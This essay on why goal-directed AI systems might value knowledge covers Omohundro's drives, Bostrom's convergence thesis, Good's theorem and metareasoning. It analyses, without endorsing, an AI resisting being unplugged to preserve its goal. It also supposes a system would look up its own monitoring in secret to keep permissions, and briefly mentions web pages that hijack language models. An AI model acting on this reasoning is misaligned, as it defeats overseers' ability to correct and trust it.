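# The instrumental value of knowledge and discovery to goal-directed AI systems

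## Why a system with other goals might want knowledge

Knowledge has instrumental value for an artificial intelligence (AI) system when it helps the system achieve something other than knowledge. The subject is part of a wider debate about how very capable AI systems would behave, and how much anyone could predict without knowing their ultimate goals. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set the terms of the debate between 2007 and 2012. Both argued that systems with very different goals would have reason to adopt some of the same means, including acquiring certain kinds of knowledge.

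A goal-directed system acts to bring about some outcome. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applies the idea to any system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether engineers built it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. The system values its final goal for its own sake, and anything it values only as a means to that goal has instrumental value.

A system that runs a paint factory might have one final goal, to make as much sound paint as possible. That goal doesn't mention chemistry, but some batches separate in the tin, and a system that understands why can change the recipe instead of throwing the batches away. It therefore has a reason to learn some chemistry, which it wouldn't have if its goal were to make chairs. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point by noting that people buy plane tickets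 because they want to go somewhere, and don't need a separate urge to buy them.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

Omohundro's argument starts from the economist's idea of a rational agent. Such an agent has a utility function, which scores possible outcomes by how good they are, and a set of probabilities, which represent its beliefs. It picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' scores weighted by their probabilities. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) argues that a machine has reason to behave this way because other ways of behaving waste resources. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive round in circles, using up fuel and time and ending no better off. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such faults.

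In *The Basic AI Drives*, the standard reference, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) derives four tendencies that almost any goal would produce. The system would use its resources efficiently, preserve itself, acquire more resources, and look for new ways to raise its utility, which he calls creativity. He calls such tendencies "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His stock example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games. The robot has reason to resist being unplugged because it can't win games while unplugged.

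None of these drives is for knowledge in general. *The Basic AI Drives* does include a drive for systems to model their own operation, which amounts to a drive toward self-knowledge. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, credits creativity with "new concepts, algorithms, theorems, devices, and processes". Otherwise, knowledge appears as something a system needs to be efficient or to acquire resources.

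In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) recast the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He notes that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, although filing one helps with a great many human goals. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) compares convergent means with eyesight, which evolved separately in unrelated lines of animals because it helps in nearly every environment.

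The thesis concerns most goals, and a designer could build a system that it does not apply to. Philosophers have also questioned the argument for it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, holds that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

Bostrom pairs the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If the orthogonality thesis is right, we can't assume that a clever machine will be curious, as clever people often are, and its interest in science may have to come from some other goal that science serves.

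Bostrom names five categories of convergent instrumental value. Self-preservation lets the agent continue working for its goal. Goal-content integrity means keeping its present final goals unchanged, so that it will still pursue them later. Resource acquisition supplies it with matter, energy and computing power. The two categories that concern knowledge are cognitive enhancement and technological perfection, and Bostrom hedges both heavily.

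### Cognitive enhancement

Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, which make an agent more likely to reach its final goals. Bostrom therefore expects many kinds of agents to try to improve their own rationality and intelligence, and to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. He adds that some kinds of rationality, intelligence or knowledge may not be useful.

His example is an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. A shrewd bookmaker could offer this agent a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that each look attractive to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. But an agent that never bets, or never expects to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by being incoherent and avoids the effort of correcting its beliefs. Omohundro, by contrast, expects a self-improving system to remove even weaknesses that no rival currently exploits, but only if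 the repair doesn't take too many resources. Their views are therefore closer than they first appear.

Similarly, an agent may need only the facts that affect its decisions. Bostrom observes that much information is irrelevant to human goals, and that in formal models, information that will never affect any decision has no value. The paint-factory system has reason to find out why its batches separate, but not to learn the history of paint.

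The value of knowledge also depends on the agent's situation. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. Acquiring knowledge takes time and effort, storing it takes space, and using it takes processing, so an agent may be better off with less. Some agents might have final goals that include not knowing certain things. Others might benefit from ignorance when dealing with third parties, because it can make their commitments credible, and this can be more useful than the extra knowledge.

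Bostrom illustrates the cost of thinking with the sea squirt. Its larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and proceeds to digest part of its own brain, since a stationary animal has less need for complex information processing. (Academics, he adds, can sometimes observe something similar in colleagues who receive tenure.)

His strongest claim for cognitive enhancement applies only to an agent that meets two conditions. Its final goals are fairly unbounded, so there is always more to achieve, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, a system whose abilities far exceed any human's. Such an agent would value enhancement very highly because it might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. An ordinary factory controller is not in that position, so whether it should learn more chemistry depends on how much paint it would save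 and what resources the learning would take.

### Technological perfection

In Bostrom's simplest sense, technology is a more efficient way to turn given inputs into outputs the agent values. A software agent might want algorithms that let it think faster on the same hardware. An agent whose goal requires building things might want engineering methods that use less energy and cheaper materials.

He weighs the benefit against what it takes to obtain the technology, learn to use it and fit it to whatever is already in place. The benefit also depends on whose goals are used to measure it. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who fought them may have had good reasons, since the looms threatened to make their skill obsolete. He concludes that technological perfection is a convergent goal only if one judges each technology in its social setting and by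 the final values of a specified agent.

Bostrom makes the case most confidently for a singleton, a superintelligent agent without serious rivals. It would have reason to perfect the technologies that helped it shape the world, probably including self-replicating space probes. Yet even a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped if it foresaw no use for it, or cared too little about the distant future to invest resources in it now. Its final values or an earlier commitment might also forbid the research. If it doubted its own stability, it might avoid inventions that would help a rebellion or make a collapse worse.

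Knowledge does not fit neatly into any one of Bostrom's categories of things an agent might seek. He classes a faster algorithm as technology, although it makes the agent think faster. Matter and energy have their own category, although an agent may obtain both by knowing something that others do not.

### Three routes from knowledge to a goal

It helps more to ask how knowledge pays. It can improve a choice, raise the system's own capability, or bring in resources.

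Suppose a paint factory can buy resin from two suppliers, and a test would show whose resin is contaminated. The test has value because its result may change the order. Once the order has gone out, the result is of little further use unless the same choice recurs. Bostrom describes a case in which the search for knowledge never ends. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, spend extra resources on checking repeatedly that there really are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. Each check is worth much less than the one before, but so long as no other action has a higher expected utility, the agent keeps testing and acquiring the means to test.

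Knowledge makes a system more capable when it improves performance across many later choices, including ones nobody has foreseen. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot that improves its search algorithm, its procedure for examining possible moves. The robot does the work of discovery once and benefits for the rest of its working life, so an earlier discovery is worth more than a later one. In the AGI-08 talk he says that a system which makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, will have "better performance forever". How much a system gains depends on its horizon, which is how far into the future results count toward its goal.

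Knowledge can bring a system resources even if the system never applies that knowledge itself. The paint factory might discover a pigment unsuited to its own products, license the formula to a carmaker, and spend the money on resin, computing time, or more research. Resources can also be turned back into knowledge, as when Omohundro's chess robot seeks money for chess books and tutors. Bostrom imagines an agent that cares only about one small region of space but still gathers resources far outside it, partly to build computers that work out better uses for the resources inside the region.

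Discovery can also be a system's final goal. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Another is the machine in an old thought experiment that seizes the Earth's resources to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. From the outside, such a machine might look much like one that seeks knowledge in order to make paint. But the paint-maker has no reason to keep learning once more knowledge would not help it make paint, whereas the pi calculator still has reason to calculate more digits.

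### Observed facts, proofs and techniques

The value of learning also depends on what a system learns. Some facts can be learned only by observation. The factory's controller cannot work out by reasoning how damp the warehouse is tonight; it needs a sensor, or someone who has one. Such facts become outdated as the world changes. Others may also have them, and Omohundro expects systems to obtain information by trading, spying and breaking in as well as through better sensors. In his Summit talk, he applies the same test of usefulness to stored information. Memories exist to improve later decisions, so a system should give full space to a lesson about tigers and none to a record of something that will never happen again.

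Truths reached by proof or calculation are different, because the system already has all the information from which they follow. Suppose the factory must run 40 batches through one mixer and has a record of the cleaning time between any two colours. The best order follows from that record, but there are about 8 × 10^47 possible orders. An agent with unlimited computing power would work out the best one at once and gain nothing from being told it. An agent has reason to spend resources on finding it only if it cannot immediately draw every logical consequence of what it knows.

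Omohundro uses his "resource balance principle" to determine how much a system should devote to knowledge. A system should divide its resources so that the last unit given to each use adds the same expected utility. If another hour on theorems would add more than another hour on anything else, the system should spend it on theorems. He lists effort on mathematical theorems alongside hardware for sense organs and storage for memories, and gives none of them special status.

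A technique is a way of doing something, and its value comes from repeated use. If a scheduling method takes 30 hours of computing to develop and saves one hour a week, it takes thirty weeks to save as much time as went into it, so developing it isn't worthwhile for a factory due to close in ten weeks. *Instrumental convergence* therefore suggests that an agent that is going to think about technology at all should do so early, to spread the effort of an invention over more uses. The same work can produce both a truth and a technique. A proof that a better schedule exists establishes a truth about mixers and colours, and if it also shows how to construct the schedule, it gives the factory a technique.

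### Who receives the gain

If the chess robot discovers a better search algorithm, it can use that algorithm in later games. A system's gains can also pass to its successors. Omohundro expects a self-modifying system to plan for its future versions and to make its present goals very clear so that later modifications will serve them.

Whether a successor counts as the same agent is less obvious for software than for people. Bostrom points out that advanced programs might copy themselves exactly, swap memories and download skills. He suggests that, for some purposes, such agents might be told apart by their final values rather than by their bodies or memories. On that view, a discovery that helps only a later version still serves the present system's final goals if the later version shares them. If the later version has other goals, the discovery may not serve the present system's goals and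 may even hinder them.

The developer is a third possible recipient, which Omohundro's chess example leaves out. Suppose an AI system finds a cheaper way to train AI systems. The company that runs it may use the method to build a replacement or cut costs, and may retire the system before it benefits. The system had an instrumental reason to look for the method only if the company's gain also served the system's own final goal. A company's profit from AI discoveries is therefore good evidence that discoveries make money, but much weaker evidence that the systems had their own reasons to make them.

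## How information improves a choice

Information can improve a choice only if the agent could learn something that would change what it chooses. Decision theorists measure the gain as the value of information, which is the expected utility of choosing after learning something minus the expected utility of choosing without it.

Suppose an agent has to pick one act and can run a test first. Write P(e) for the probability it gives to each possible result e, EU(a) for the expected utility of an act a on its present beliefs, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of the same act once the agent has learned e. Then:

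value of information = Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) − max EU(a)

Here Σ sums over the possible results, and "max" gives the value of the best available act. The term before the minus sign covers the case where the agent sees the result before choosing, so it can choose a different act for each result. The term after it covers the case where the agent must choose a single act now.

### Surveying for ore

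A mining company believes that ore lies at site A with probability 0.6, and otherwise at site B. It can dig at only one site. The right choice yields 100 units of utility and the wrong one yields nothing. Without a survey, the company digs at A, for an expected utility of 60. With a perfect survey, it would always dig at the right site, for an expected utility of 100, so the survey is worth 40 units.

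Suppose a survey indicates the right site 80 percent of the time, wherever the ore is. If it indicates A, the company becomes 86 percent sure that the ore is at A. If it indicates B, the company becomes 73 percent sure that the ore is at B. In both cases the company does best to follow the survey. Its expected payoff is then 80, so the survey is worth 20.

A survey that is right 55 percent of the time is worth nothing. If it indicates B, the probability of ore at A falls from 0.6 to 0.55, and A is still the better bet. If it indicates A, the company digs there, as it would have without the survey. The survey makes the company's beliefs slightly more accurate on average but doesn't change its choice. With these numbers, any survey between 40 and 60 percent accurate is worthless, and above 60 percent each further percentage point adds one unit of value. A survey that is right less than 40 percent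 of the time is useful because the company can dig at the site it doesn't indicate. One that is right only 20 percent of the time is worth 20 units, as much as one that is right 80 percent of the time.

Surveys that are worthless individually can be valuable together. If three independent surveys, each 55 percent accurate, all indicate B, the probability of ore at B rises to about 0.55 and the company switches to B. The three together are worth about 1.2 units, but a system that valued each survey separately would reject all three.

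The value of information also depends on the agent's goal. Suppose another agent wants a shaft for storing waste, and gets 100 from digging at A, where the rock is sound, and 90 from digging at B, whether or not there is ore. It digs at A whatever the survey result, so a perfect survey is worth nothing to it. A conservation trust might want to buy whichever site has no ore, because nobody will later try to mine it. If the right purchase is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing, the trust buys B without a survey and expects 60. A perfect survey would gain it 40, the same as the mining company, although the two want opposite things.

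### Good's theorem

In "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of the argument in unpublished notes in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson published a neglected forerunner in 1931, as Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

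The proof is short. Let b be the act that the agent would choose blind.

1. The average of EU(b | e) over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly EU(b). An agent can't expect a test to make b look better, or worse, on average.
2. For each result e, the best act has an expected utility at least as high as EU(b | e), because b is still one of the options.
3. So the average for the best acts is at least EU(b), and the value of information can't be negative.

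An agent that gets free information can always ignore it and do what it was going to do. The information's value is above zero whenever the agent assigns some probability to a result after which b would no longer be among the best acts. The 55 percent survey has no such result.

The theorem concerns what the agent should expect beforehand, so true information can still lead to a worse outcome. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so the person plans to stay in. Then they ask whether it's raining and learn that it isn't. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so they go out, but it's windy and they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got without asking. Asking was still the right decision,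 because beforehand they would have expected about 9.3 from asking and only 8 from not asking.

The proof rests on several assumptions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the test must not alter the thing it tests. Lighting a match to check that it is dry, for example, uses up the match. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the best act. It must have a single probability for each possibility. The result must be true, and the agent must know exactly which of the possible results it has received. The theorem also assumes that the agent already knows everything its evidence implies, so a mathematical proof, which adds no new evidence, has no value by this formula.

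The theorem doesn't require the agent to know which decision it will face. Pettigrew shows that it still holds if the agent assigns probabilities to the decisions it might face and takes account of which one has come up before it chooses. The value of the information is then its average value across those decisions, weighted by their probabilities, so a fact that would matter a great deal in one unlikely decision may still be worth a little today.

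### Does true belief serve every goal?

Philosophers disagree about how far the usefulness of truth extends. Kornblith (1993) argues in *Epistemic normativity* that norms such as believing what the evidence supports get their force from desire, yet apply universally. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, a later commentary, explains that he can hold both views because any set of desires can give the norms their force, even without a desire for truth, so long as the creature that has them uses its beliefs to weigh costs and benefits. The mining company and the conservation trust want different things, but each will choose badly if its map is wrong.

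Stephen Stich had denied this in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He held that we have no special reason to value true beliefs, and that we should judge ways of reasoning by how well they bring about what people actually value. Somebody then has to decide which goals count. Labinaz (2015) quotes Stich as calling that step "fundamentally normative", so facts about how people reason won't settle it.

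Many truths are trivial, which is a difficulty for any view that ties reasons for belief to the value of having true beliefs. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* gives the example of a dust bunny's size. Someone who has just measured a dust bunny has a strong reason to believe the measurement. But the value of that true belief, if it has any, is tiny, so it could support only a very weak reason to hold the belief.

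Under the formula for the value of information, knowing the size of the dust bunny is worth the probability of facing a decision that depends on it, multiplied by the gain from deciding correctly. For a paint factory, that is zero or close to zero. A defender of Kornblith can reply that an agent seldom knows which of its beliefs it will later rely on, so it does better to use a reliable method for everything than to ask each time whether accuracy matters. *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* (Willoughby, 2022) also locates the usefulness in conforming to the norms, which makes the worth of any one belief less important. I think this reply gives any agent a reason to handle its evidence well, but it doesn't give any agent a reason to go and measure dust.

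The reply leaves Kornblith with a narrower claim than "true belief serves whatever one wants". Whatever its goal, a system that acts on its beliefs has reason to want accurate ones about the matters its choices depend on. Stich is right that the goal decides which matters those are, as the waste-shaft agent shows. Cases like the windy afternoon, in which a true belief happens to do harm, support his case less, because the agent couldn't have identified them in advance. Some philosophers would defend the value of true beliefs about things like the dust bunny differently. *Epistemic Normativity* (Grimm, 2009) discusses the view that truth is worth having for its own sake. But for an AI system, valuing truth in this way would be a further final goal, which a system built only to make paint wouldn't have.

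### Costs and delay

The assumption that information is free does not hold for any real system. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) links Good's theorem to the claim that agents tend to seek information, but grants that information is "never or almost never literally free".

The agent subtracts the cost of information from its expected value. If the 80 percent survey costs 25 units, the company loses 5 by buying it. A perfect survey at 30 would leave it 10 ahead, so the more expensive survey is the better buy. Pettigrew adds that the agent should compare the survey with whatever else it could do in the same time, including activities unrelated to gathering evidence. An AI system's costs might include sensor readings, paid database queries and computing time, and costs are the exception it will meet most often in ordinary work.

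Delay can do serious harm even when each piece of information is free. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and put off its decision. If its rule is never to turn free information down, it never acts. Good's theorem doesn't justify that rule, because the theorem compares choosing now with learning something and then choosing. An AI system with no deadline could also put off acting forever if its designers told it to be sure first.

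### Agents that weigh risk or probability differently

The theorem still holds for someone who is cautious about money in the ordinary way. If a second million matters less to them than the first, their utilities can reflect that, and free information still can't hurt in expectation. But the theorem can fail for an agent that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory that allows this, and her *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) shows that such an agent can sometimes be rational to stop looking for evidence, because the risk that new evidence will mislead it outweighs what it stands to gain from evidence that doesn't.

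A pair of lotteries devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows how this happens. Each has 100 tickets, and the agent holds one without knowing its number. Tickets 1 to 89 pay £1 million in the rich lottery and nothing in the poor one, whatever the agent chooses. In both lotteries, the agent chooses whether tickets 90 to 100 pay £1 million each, or ticket 90 pays nothing and tickets 91 to 100 pay £5 million each. Allais claimed that many people play safe in the rich lottery, where that guarantees them £1 million, but gamble in the poor one, and that this isn't irrational.

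Suppose we offer such a person a free hint about whether their ticket is one of the eleven. If it is, the two lotteries no longer differ, so the person will make the same choice in both. If they would gamble, the hint leads them to take the gamble they had turned down in the rich lottery. If they would play safe, it leads them to give up the gamble they preferred in the poor lottery. Either way, they would pay not to hear the hint in one of the lotteries.

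Developers often train AI systems to maximise average reward, which gives bad outcomes no extra weight, so this exception probably won't arise by accident. But a developer worried about disasters might deliberately build in a strong aversion to the worst outcomes, and the system might then have reason to skip a useful test. It could avoid this problem if it could bind itself beforehand to its original choice.

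Imprecise probabilities cause a similar failure. When an agent has so little evidence that no single probability seems right, it may use a range instead. One rule for such an agent, which statisticians call Γ-maximin, is to find each option's lowest expected value across the range and choose the option whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose this agent can bet on a fair coin, winning 3 on heads and losing 2 on tails. The bet is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent accepts. A sealed envelope holds a card, and the agent has no idea how likely the card is to be red. Before the agent bets, someone who has seen both the coin and the card truthfully tells it that either the coin landed heads and the card is red, or the coin landed tails and the card isn't red. The probability of heads is now the same as the probability of red, which could be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case the bet loses 2,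 so the agent declines it. The agent would also have declined if told that the coin landed heads and the card isn't red, or the coin landed tails and the card is red. It knew beforehand that either report would lead it to decline a bet worth 0.5.

Statisticians call this widening of the range "dilation". Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent that represents its uncertainty as a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even information relevant to the prediction it has to make. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld found in 2008 that such agents may in effect accept a loss to avoid free evidence. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, confirm that Good's theorem doesn't hold for imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories, but they warn that the result depends on how one thinks an agent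 should handle a sequence of choices. An AI system would have this problem if its designers had it consult several models of the world and guard against the worst of them, but not if it averaged the models into one probability.

An agent that treats its own choice as evidence can also make the mistake of refusing free information. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave behind a second box with a visible $1,000. Followers of evidential decision theory, who judge an act by what it indicates as well as by what it causes, take only the closed box. Skyrms expects them to refuse a free look inside it before choosing, because they would then take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. It's hard to say how often this would matter for AI, since it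 depends on how a system reasons about its own choices. But anyone with a copy of a program can run it in advance, so good predictors are easier to find for AI systems than for people.

### Bad sources and watchful opponents

Information can harm an agent that misreads it. Pettigrew describes a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner answers "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. An agent can take a bet that pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. If the agent doesn't ask about the colour, it declines, because the bet loses a third of a unit on average. If it asks and takes the answer at face value, it thinks teal has an even chance and accepts, whichever answer it hears. Asking therefore always leads it to accept a bet that loses on average, even though every answer is true. An agent that knew how the owner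 chose his words would realise that "teal or ochre" means ochre. AI systems that learn from product pages, press releases and other people's summaries will often face sources that select what they report, and they can make the same error unless they account for how the source makes that selection.

Other inputs change what an agent believes without informing it. Ulysses expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he doesn't count that as learning. Skyrms argues that an agent should value a coming change of belief only if, supposing it will later give a claim some probability, it gives the claim that same probability now. He shows that when this condition holds, the theorem extends even to changes of belief that no statement of the evidence could capture. When the condition fails, the agent may do well to avoid the input or, like Ulysses, to make sure it can't act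 on it. Current AI agents face a similar problem, because a web page can contain text written to take over any language model that reads it. An agent that can't reliably resist such text may do better to leave the page unread.

Information can also change how others behave. Suppose the 80 percent ore survey is free, but the landowner will add 30 to the price of either site if he sees the company surveying. The company now expects 50 with the survey and 60 without it. The theorem fails here because learning changes what the available acts are worth. The economist Thomas Schelling made such cases well known in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he observed that a threat can't influence someone who doesn't receive it. Bostrom similarly allowed that ignorance might make an agent's commitments credible. Secret knowledge, by contrast, can benefit its holder. The economist Jack Hirshleifer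 showed how a trader can profit privately from learning something before the rest of the market.

AI systems seem likely to meet this exception wherever they bargain, and they may find it harder than people do to conceal what they know, because a developer can record everything they read. The developer may also be the one who reacts. If it would withdraw permissions from a system that looked up how it is monitored, a system that needed those permissions would have a reason not to look. The system would also have a reason to look in secret, just as the mining company would still expect 80 if it could survey the sites without the landowner seeing.

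## When calculation and research repay the time they take

The agent in Good's theorem knows everything its evidence implies, which philosophers call logical omniscience. The assumption comes from the rule of probability that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so an agent that obeys the rule must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same is true of every other truth of arithmetic.

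Mathematics is useful only to a limited reasoner, one that can't immediately draw every logical consequence of what it knows. Every physical computer is limited in this way. To decide how long to spend on a problem, it needs a way to represent its uncertainty about the answer and to weigh the benefit of finding out against the time and computation required.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) starts from a difficulty that the statistician Leonard Savage had raised. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can obey the theory of personal probability only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking relaxed the demand for consistency, so that a person's probabilities need only be consistent across the possibilities that the person hasn't yet ruled out, even if a logician could rule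 out more.

An ideal agent asked whether 8,051 is prime gives "yes" a probability of zero. Under Hacking's rule, someone who hasn't tried to factorise the number may treat both answers as possible. About 11 percent of whole numbers around that size are prime, so 11 percent is a reasonable starting probability. Seeing that the number is odd raises the figure to about 22 percent, and seeing that neither 3 nor 5 divides it raises it to about 42 percent. Then the person notices that 83 × 97 = 8,051, and the probability falls to zero. Good called a probability that can change through thought alone a "dynamic probability". He applied the idea to chess, where the rules and the position already settle the result of perfect play, but no player can calculate that far.

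Hacking's rule allows someone to start at 11 percent, but it equally allows 90. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a principled way to choose probabilities before a proof is found. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 50 percent must buy or sell shares in it at 50 cents. A slow theorem prover gradually settles the statements. The reasoner meets their "logical induction criterion" if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

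The criterion forces the reasoner to learn patterns. Suppose it kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell it a share each time and come out ahead, because only about one share in ten would pay out. To avoid such losses, the reasoner has to lower its price to about 10 cents, long before it can compute the digits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the paper, sketches a similar argument that each price must eventually settle, because a trader could keep buying low and selling high if the price swung back and forth forever.

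This demand is much weaker than the traditional one, which is that nobody should be able to construct a Dutch book against the reasoner. A bookmaker who knows the factors of 8,051 can do that to anyone who gives "8,051 is prime" a probability above zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program could meet their criterion, but they call the program "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. It also has no way to decide what to think about next.

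### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald took up that decision in "Principles of Metareasoning" (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when James Matheson applied the theory of the value of information to calculation, and Good independently proposed using the same idea to control a chess program's search.

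The value of computation is the expected improvement in a choice from further calculation, minus the cost of the time and resources used. If P(r) is the agent's probability for each possible result r of the calculation, then in the simplest case, where the agent acts straight afterwards:

value of computation = Σ P(r) × max EU(a | r) − max EU(a) − cost

Leaving aside the time taken, this is the formula for the value of information. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the result of thinking as internal information, unlike the external information that a survey or sensor provides.

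Suppose a chess robot estimates that move A gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and move B a 50 percent chance. Ten more seconds of analysis would either raise its estimate for B to 70 percent or lower it to 30, with equal probability. If the estimate rises, the robot switches to B and gains 10 percentage points. If it falls, the robot still plays A. The expected benefit is therefore 5 points. If using ten seconds of its clock lowers its chance of winning by 2 points, the net benefit is 3 points. But if the analysis could move the estimate for B only to 55 or 45, the robot would play A either way and lose 2 points by thinking.

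Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the general form for a rival to the current favourite:

expected benefit = ∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over values of x above α

α is the value of the move that looks best now, and p(x) is the probability density of the alternative move's value after the calculation. The integral is the expected amount by which the alternative will exceed α, with results below α counted as zero. The net value of a calculation is its expected benefit minus the loss from the time it takes. The stopping rule is to keep doing the calculation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, and then make the move that looks best.

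Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, tried this approach in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that also skips lines of play that can't affect the choice, although both evaluated positions in the same way. Russell's improved version won six games to two against an alpha-beta program that searched six moves ahead, and it examined 76,371 positions while its opponent examined 4,640,323. Eight games is a small sample, and the figures leave out the effort of choosing which positions to examine. But the 60-fold difference suggests that most of the alpha-beta program's calculations had no bearing on its moves.

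The programs simplified the problem by treating each calculation as the last before acting, which can make an agent stop too early. Suppose each round of analysis is equally likely to move B up or down by 8 points and carries a half-point penalty for the time it takes. One round would move B from 50 to 58 or 42, still below A's 60, so a robot that looks only one round ahead skips the analysis. But if the first round raises B to 58, a second would move it to 66 or 50. A robot that plans for both rounds can expect to gain 1.5 points and lose 0.75 in time penalties. The full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore counts the improvement from a calculation followed by the best possible continuation, minus the penalty for the whole sequence.

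When each calculation lowers an agent's payoff by a fixed amount, Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of calculations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by that amount. If perfect information would be worth 40 units and each calculation subtracts 2, the agent should expect to do no more than 20. Some problems also have a firm maximum. For example, an agent might be choosing between an option with a known success rate and one whose rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If each simulation of the unknown option subtracts a thousandth of the value of a success, the agent should never run more than 247. In other problems there is no maximum. When the results keep cancelling out, the agent can be right to continue even after its simulations have subtracted more than the decision was worth, because that loss can't be recovered and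 one more simulation still looks worthwhile.

Choosing which calculation to do also takes time. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, show that this choice can be computationally hard. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* suggests that perfect metareasoning would often do worse than none, since a good reasoner could reach the same answer with less computation by working on the problem directly. Some metareasoning can still be better than either perfect metareasoning or none. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose a different standard, under which an agent is optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. The designer, or a long process of training, can then settle much of what is worth thinking about.

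### Why most theorems don't matter to most decisions

The equation 3,482 × 7,119 = 24,788,358 is a theorem of arithmetic, and it is useful to someone who has to multiply those two numbers. There are infinitely many such truths, and any one decision depends on very few of them. A famous theorem may be no more useful than an obscure one. The controller of a paint factory would run its mixers the same way whether the Riemann hypothesis was true or false, so a proof would be useless for that decision and the effort of finding one would be wasted.

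Even when a decision does depend on a mathematical claim, an agent can often act on a good guess. Suppose the controller could use a fast formula that nobody has proved, and is 99 percent sure that the formula is correct. Using it gains 10 units if it is correct and loses 90 if it isn't, for an average gain of 9. With a proof or disproof, the controller would use the formula only if it were correct and could expect 9.9, so settling the question is worth 0.9 of a unit. If an error would lose 900 units, settling the question is worth 9. A proof of something that everyone already believes is therefore most useful where mistakes would cause very large losses, as they might in the software of a reactor or a bank.

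The value of a calculation also depends on what else the agent could do. Hay and colleagues give an example with two uncertain options and a fallback. One option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the other 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability. Finding out the true value of either option subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff. If the fallback is worth 0, the agent should investigate the first option, because the second beats the fallback even at its lower value. If the fallback is worth 1, the agent should start with the second option. So calculations have no fixed ranking by usefulness, even for an agent whose goal never changes.

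### How long research takes to pay for itself

The value of computation, as given above, covers a single choice, but research may produce a technique that helps the agent in all its later work. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies the related problem of how to divide resources between planning a solution and carrying it out.

The model here is an illustration rather than a published result. The controller can make one unit of paint a day, and the factory will run for T days. If it starts at once, it makes T units. Alternatively, it can spend d days on research, making no paint, and then work at the higher rate of 1 + g. It then makes (T − d)(1 + g) units. Research yields more paint if:

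T > d(1 + g)/g

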